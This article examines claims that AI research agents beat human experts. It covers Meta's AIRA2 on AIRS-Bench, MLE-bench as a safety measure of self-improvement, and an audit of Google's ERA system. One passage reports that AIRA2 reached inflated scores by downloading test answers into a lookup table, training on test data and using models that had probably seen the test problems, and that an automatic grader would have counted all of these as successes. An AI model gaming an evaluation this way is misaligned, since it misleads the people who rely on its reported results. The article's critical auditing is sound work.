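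Meta tested AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks drawn from recent machine-learning papers. The tasks range from predicting molecular properties to answering questions about financial reports. The agent has to match or beat the best result on record. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark provides no starting code, so an agent has to develop the whole solution itself.

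AIRA2 beat the recorded result on 11 of the 20 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues checked all the solution code by hand and found that only six of the 11 results were free of apparent problems. Four of the six involve predicting properties of molecules in one dataset, QM9, where AIRA2 reduced the error by 8–29%. In the other two, AIRA2 reduced the error in forecasting demand for shared rides by 10% and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.4% on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

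The other five results show how an agent can score well without solving the problem. On the questions about financial reports, AIRA2 downloaded the original dataset, including the test answers, and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the published 0.78. On another pronoun task, it trained on data that included the test set. For the remaining three, it used language models that had probably seen the test problems or had already been trained on a very similar task. An automatic grader would have counted all 11 results as successes.

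The six clean results are evidence of transfer, since the tasks come from research papers rather than contests. However, four of the six come from one collection, which limits their variety. AIRA2 also used its usual eight GPUs for about 72 hours per task, about 24 times the GPU-hours in the benchmark's standard budget of one H200 for 24 hours. Nobody knows how well the original researchers would have done with that much computing power.

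The methods also resemble those used on Kaggle. AIRA2 mostly combined several existing kinds of model and averaged their predictions, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues themselves describe as competition-style optimisation rather than a fundamental advance. A paper that introduces a new model often reports only that model's result, so an agent can beat it by combining the model with others. Combining models is a useful skill, but inventing a new one is harder.

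*MLS-Bench* (2026) is a better test of whether an agent has found a method that generalizes. Each of its 140 research tasks has at least three strong human baselines and tests the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. An agent that only tuned its method to one dataset should do badly in the other settings. The benchmark also limits how much larger than the baseline an agent's model can be, so the agent can't win just by using a bigger model.

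Correlations between benchmarks could also provide evidence. If agents that score higher on MLE-bench also score higher on medical imaging, an agent's MLE-bench medal rate would help predict how well it does on medical imaging. ReX-MLE includes only three agents, which is too few to tell. R&D-Agent has the highest published score of the three on both benchmarks, but ML-Master scores higher than AIDE on MLE-bench and lower on ReX-MLE. The agents also used different language models for their published MLE-bench scores.

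Even a strong correlation between scores on two benchmarks would need careful interpretation, because newer language models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on unrelated benchmarks can rise together. A more useful study would run many scaffolds with the same language model on both benchmarks, to see whether the changes that win more medals on one also raise scores on the other. If the scores are correlated, the best agent on both benchmarks could still be far behind human experts on one of them.

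### MLE-bench as evidence about automated AI research

AI companies also have reason to care what a medal shows because a model that can do AI research could help build its successor, and progress might then become too fast for safety work to keep up. OpenAI monitors this risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

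In the o1 system card, OpenAI describes MLE-bench as a measure of both progress towards model self-improvement and general ability as an agent. The card reports medal rates for one attempt and for several.

Self-improvement later became one of three main risk categories in the framework, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the framework's second version, reports that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's tests of self-improvement include MLE-bench-30, the 30 competitions that Meta used for AIRA2; PaperBench-10, which tests whether a model can reproduce research papers; and OpenAI PRs, which is based on code changes made by the company's own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High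 in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risks, but not in self-improvement.

When a medal rate is used to test safety rather than to support a claim of beating experts, a low rate is more informative than a high one. Building a prediction pipeline is only part of AI research, so a high rate doesn't show that a model can choose a promising research question or run a project for months. But a model that can't build a decent pipeline is unlikely to manage harder research on its own.

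In a safety test, the most dangerous errors are the ones that make a model look weaker than it is. In 2024, GPT-4o's medal rate ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% depending on the scaffold, so a company that used a poor scaffold could have seriously underestimated its model. Leaked answers would instead make a model look more capable of research than it is. For a safety test, the company should use the best scaffold and a generous budget, even though this would be unfair in a comparison with human experts.

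MLE-bench gave stronger evidence that agents' general ability was limited when the best agent won medals in 17% of attempts. Several agents now exceed 70%, so medal rates provide little evidence of such limits, and companies need harder tests or direct evidence from their own research.

OpenAI has begun publishing some direct evidence. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI also reported that every category of research activity had increased since the start of the year.

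Evidence from real research is more relevant than a medal rate, but outsiders can't easily check it. An increase in research activity could also come from more staff or computing power, and more experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries. A stronger study would randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without the system, give all teams the same computing budget, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

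## Auditing a published claim: Google's ERA system

In May 2026, *Nature* published a paper on Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that writes scientific software. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), where one of the project's leaders is a professor, announced in *AI System Automates Coding for Scientific Research* that ERA outperforms software written by experts. The paper, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), makes several narrower claims, some with much stronger evidence than others.

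### How ERA works

A user gives ERA a task, the data and a metric, and can add research ideas, such as a summary of a published method. ERA keeps every program the language model writes, with its score, in a tree. At each step, it picks one program and prompts the model to improve it.

A greedy loop would always pick the best program so far. ERA picks the program u with the highest value of

rank score of u + c × (1/T) × √N / (1 + V(u))

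Better programs have higher rank scores. T is the number of programs in the tree, V(u) is one plus the number of programs descended from u, and N is the sum of V over the whole tree. The second term shrinks as the model builds more programs on u, so ERA can return to a less explored branch when a promising one stops improving. The constant c controls how readily it switches branches. Most of the paper's experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model.

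### The Kaggle comparison

On 16 Playground contests from 2023, ERA had a higher average percentile on the public leaderboard than a single model call, the best of 1,000 calls, or AIDE. But Google developed ERA on these contests. In their replies to referees, published in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* (2026), the developers say that some of them spent about six months improving the system on Kaggle contests. They also tuned c on this benchmark. The percentiles therefore probably overstate how well ERA would do on new contests, and a single test on the 2024 Playground series would have been more convincing.

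Private leaderboard ranks would also have been better evidence, because the developers used public scores to choose the design. The human opponents are weak, since Playground is a practice series. In one version of the test, humans gave ERA general tips for winning Kaggle contests, and in another they told it to write its own gradient-boosting library. This advice raised the scores substantially, so those results show what ERA can do with human guidance.

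AIDE was the only outside agent in the comparison. A referee asked for comparisons with newer agents, including Agent K, and the developers replied that Agent K's results were qualitatively similar to ERA's. They also reported that ERA and AlphaEvolve, another Google system, had performed about equally in internal tests.

Another referee asked what would happen if ERA always built on its best program. The developers said elsewhere in their replies that tree search had clearly beaten greedy methods on Kaggle, but the paper gives no numbers. A greedy comparison is the most important missing control, because greedy loops have matched more elaborate agents in other studies.

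The developers told the referees that they included the Kaggle results mainly to explain how they had designed the system. The results work well for that purpose but are poor evidence of expert-level performance.

### The single-cell comparison

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in individual cells. When the data come from several laboratories or batches, technical differences can hide biological ones. Batch integration is meant to remove technical differences while keeping cell types distinct. The public benchmark OpenProblems tests integration methods on six datasets with 13 metrics and averages the 78 results into a score between 0 and 1.

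Aygün and colleagues kept the benchmark's data out of the search. For each of 11 starting ideas, they ran three searches of 500 programs on 20,000 cells from a separate dataset. They took the best program from each search, used another 20,000 cells to choose among the three, and tested the winner on the benchmark's 1.7 million cells.

Nine of the ideas were summaries of published methods. ERA's version beat the published one in eight cases, and its best program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method. That program was based on BBKNN, which matches each cell with similar cells in every batch, but it first corrected the data with ComBat. Adding the same correction to the published BBKNN code also improved it. Much of the gain therefore came from combining two human methods that nobody on the leaderboard had combined.

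The researchers also tuned the settings of the published methods, and ERA still outperformed them. This is a useful control, but the tuning had a much smaller budget than ERA did. A method with eight settings got 40 trials, while ERA wrote 1,500 programs for each idea.

According to the paper's abstract, 40 of ERA's methods beat everything on the leaderboard. Those 40 are out of 87 methods, most of which combine pairs of the same 11 programs, so they are far from independent successes.

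Individual searches could also fail badly. One of the three BBKNN searches produced a program that completed only 30 of the 78 measurements. Aygün and colleagues rightly counted missing measurements as zero, and their selection rule chose a better program. A user who ran only one search might have ended up with the program that failed.

A referee questioned whether a higher score on this benchmark means better biology. The benchmark's cell-type labels come partly from earlier computer models, and removing differences between patients may also remove real biological variation. This criticism applies equally to the human methods, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it limits how useful a 14% gain is to a biologist.

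### The COVID-19 comparison

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions from expert teams and combines them into an official ensemble. Each forecast covers the current week and the next three in 52 states and territories. The metric penalises forecasts that are far from the true number and ranges that are too wide or miss that number. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's average score was 26 and the ensemble's was 29 (lower is better). The ensemble is a strong baseline because it usually scores better than the individual teams.

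However, the teams made their forecasts live, while ERA made its forecasts afterwards. Aygün and colleagues used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, and acknowledge that this ignores any differences from the data available at the time. Hospitals can correct or add to their figures later, so ERA may have had more accurate recent numbers than the teams.

The published schedule suggests a more serious problem. ERA built a new model every two weeks, and the researchers chose each one by its scores on forecasts from the previous six weeks. The first model's test forecasts start on 16 November 2024, and it was chosen on forecasts dated 5 October to 9 November. But the forecast dated 9 November runs to the end of the month, so nobody could have scored all of it by 16 November. If the selection scores covered all four weeks of every forecast, as the schedule indicates,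 6 of the 24 weekly results used to choose the model came from the test period. This is leakage, although its effect on the final score could be small.

The schedule also lists test forecasts dated as late as 31 May, which doesn't fit with data from 1 May. The researchers could fix both problems by repeating the test with archived copies of the data and scoring each model only on outcomes known at the time.

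The abstract also reports that 14 ERA models beat the ensemble. These results cover only three weeks in April 2025 and come from roughly 50 models, many of them combinations of the same human methods. The best model scored 11.63, and the ensemble scored 12.85. That model had ranked second on the earlier validation weeks, so its success was probably not just luck. But the model from the season-long test did worse than the ensemble in the same three weeks, scoring 14.39. The developers told the referees that they had chosen these weeks blindly and that the model happened to do poorly in them. Confirming that model's lead over the ensemble would take more than one season of evidence, since the lead reversed in these three weeks.

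### The best-of-N control

A referee asked how much of ERA's success came from making many attempts. In April 2026, the developers added a comparison with best-of-N on the single-cell task, where higher scores are better, and on a flu forecasting task, where lower scores are better.

| Language model | Single-cell: best-of-N | Single-cell: ERA | Flu: best-of-N | Flu: ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
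| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

Each figure is the best of three experiments. Aygün and colleagues put the typical variation at around 0.01 for single-cell scores and 1 for flu. If these are standard deviations between experiments, the difference between two best-of-three scores has a standard deviation of about 0.011 for single-cell and 1.1 for flu. ERA's single-cell lead with Claude (0.0073) and its deficit with GPT-5 (0.0069) would then both be less than one standard deviation, and its leads with the other three models would be about two.

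The flu results are clearer. ERA's leads with Mistral and the two Gemini models are far larger than the noise, while its lead with Claude is negligible. Its lead of 3.49 with GPT-5 is hard to judge because GPT-5's results varied more than those of the other models.

ERA won nine of the ten comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of winning at least nine would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. Tree search therefore probably helps, but the choice of language model can matter more. GPT-5 with best-of-N beat every ERA result on the single-cell task, and on the flu task it beat ERA running on three of the other four models.

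The paper is unclear about whether ERA and best-of-N had equal numbers of attempts. The table's caption gives N as 1,000, while the methods section gives 128 programs for ERA. If both figures are correct, best-of-N had almost eight times as many attempts, which makes ERA's wins more impressive. Even if both had 128 attempts, they would have used different amounts of compute, because ERA's prompts include earlier code.

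The scores also come from validation data. If ERA used the same data to guide its search, its scores may be more inflated than those of best-of-N. Testing each method's chosen programs on new data would show whether this happened.

### The other four tasks

ERA also did well on four other tasks, but each comparison has a weakness. On a time-series benchmark, its error was 0.671, against 0.679 for the best entry on the 18 May 2025 leaderboard. A referee objected that stronger entries had since appeared. The developers kept the old leaderboard because the benchmark's data and scoring had changed, but the final abstract no longer claims state-of-the-art forecasting.

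ERA's three best programs for labelling satellite images had overlap scores of 0.80 to 0.82, compared with 0.762 for the best of five published methods. The paper mentions only a training set and a test set for this task, so ERA may have used test scores to guide its search.

ERA's program for difficult integrals came within 3% of the correct value on 17 of 19. The standard routine failed on all 19, but the researchers had chosen those integrals because it failed on them.

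ERA's first model for predicting neuron activity in a zebrafish brain beat every existing method except at forecasting one step ahead. The researchers then ran a separate search for one-step forecasts, and the resulting model beat the existing methods at those too.

### What an outsider could repeat

The paper's supplement lists the average cost of each program ERA tries, from which a reader can estimate the cost of a whole search.

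| | Single-cell | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs per search | 500 | 2,000 |
| Running time per program | 8.0 minutes on a T4 GPU | 1.2 minutes without a GPU |
| Total running time | 67 hours | 40 hours |
| Input tokens | 8.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Output tokens | 2.1 million | 6.8 million |

At $1 per GPU-hour, the three searches for one single-cell method would cost about $200 plus model calls, which most laboratories could afford. The zebrafish task is far more expensive because each program takes 192 minutes on average, so even a search of 300 programs would need 961 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the human work of writing prompts, filtering ideas and checking code.

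The check that takes the least compute is to run ERA's winning single-cell program on the public benchmark and see whether it scores 14% higher than ComBat. Outsiders can do this without a language model because Google has published ERA's best programs.

Repeating the search is harder. The public code repository, Google Research's *ERA*, contains a basic version of the tree search, an example from one of the 16 Kaggle contests, and notebooks for two scientific tasks. Referees who saw an earlier release complained that it lacked the prompts, scoring programs and settings needed to reproduce the paper's results. For tasks without a notebook, an outsider would have to rebuild much of this material from the paper. The Kaggle example also depends on Gemini, a closed model.

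### Live forecasts since the paper

Live forecasting removes the main weaknesses of the COVID-19 test, because forecasters cannot use corrected data or future outcomes. According to Google Research (2026), the company began submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC in November 2025, and later joined the CDC's projects for COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy of the season for all three viruses, ahead of the official ensembles.

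The live-season result is better evidence than the retrospective one, but it supports a slightly different claim. The developers used a single program for each disease that season instead of running a new search every two weeks. Specialists also led the project, so the result shows what experts can do with ERA rather than what it can do alone. The biostatistician who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards is a consultant to the project, which is a reason for someone else to recalculate the rankings.

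Google scientists and their collaborators have also applied ERA to other problems, including mapping carbon dioxide and forecasting retail sales. A test by a group with no connection to Google, on a task that group chose, would be stronger evidence that the system works for other people.

### Results of the audit

| Check | What the paper did | Strongest sentence the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
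| Human baseline | Used practice contests, published single-cell methods and the official COVID-19 ensemble | "ERA's best single-cell program beats the best method on a specialist leaderboard." |
| Human code | Gave ERA summaries of nine published methods and tuned the originals | "ERA can improve most published methods for this task when given a description of them." |
| Automated controls | Added best-of-N with five language models, but no figures for a greedy loop | "Tree search usually beats repeated sampling, by an amount that depends on the language model." |
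| Budget and hardware | Gave costs per program, but conflicting figures for the number of attempts | "A single-cell search takes about 67 hours of running time on a modest GPU." |
| Leakage | Searched on separate single-cell data, but apparently chose COVID-19 models using outcomes from the test period | "The single-cell gain holds on datasets that ERA did not search on." |
| Noise | Usually ran three experiments and reported the best | "ERA's advantage over best-of-N is clear on flu with three of the five language models." |
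| General ability | Tested six scientific tasks, all with an automatic score | "ERA can write strong programs in several fields when people supply the metric and, often, the ideas." |
| Repeatability | Released the best programs, a basic tree search and notebooks for two tasks | "Outsiders can check the winning programs more easily than they can repeat the searches." |
| Live test | Compared COVID-19 forecasts only in retrospect; Google entered live forecasts the following season | "Specialists using ERA produced the most accurate forecasts of the 2025–26 season for three viruses, by Google's account." |
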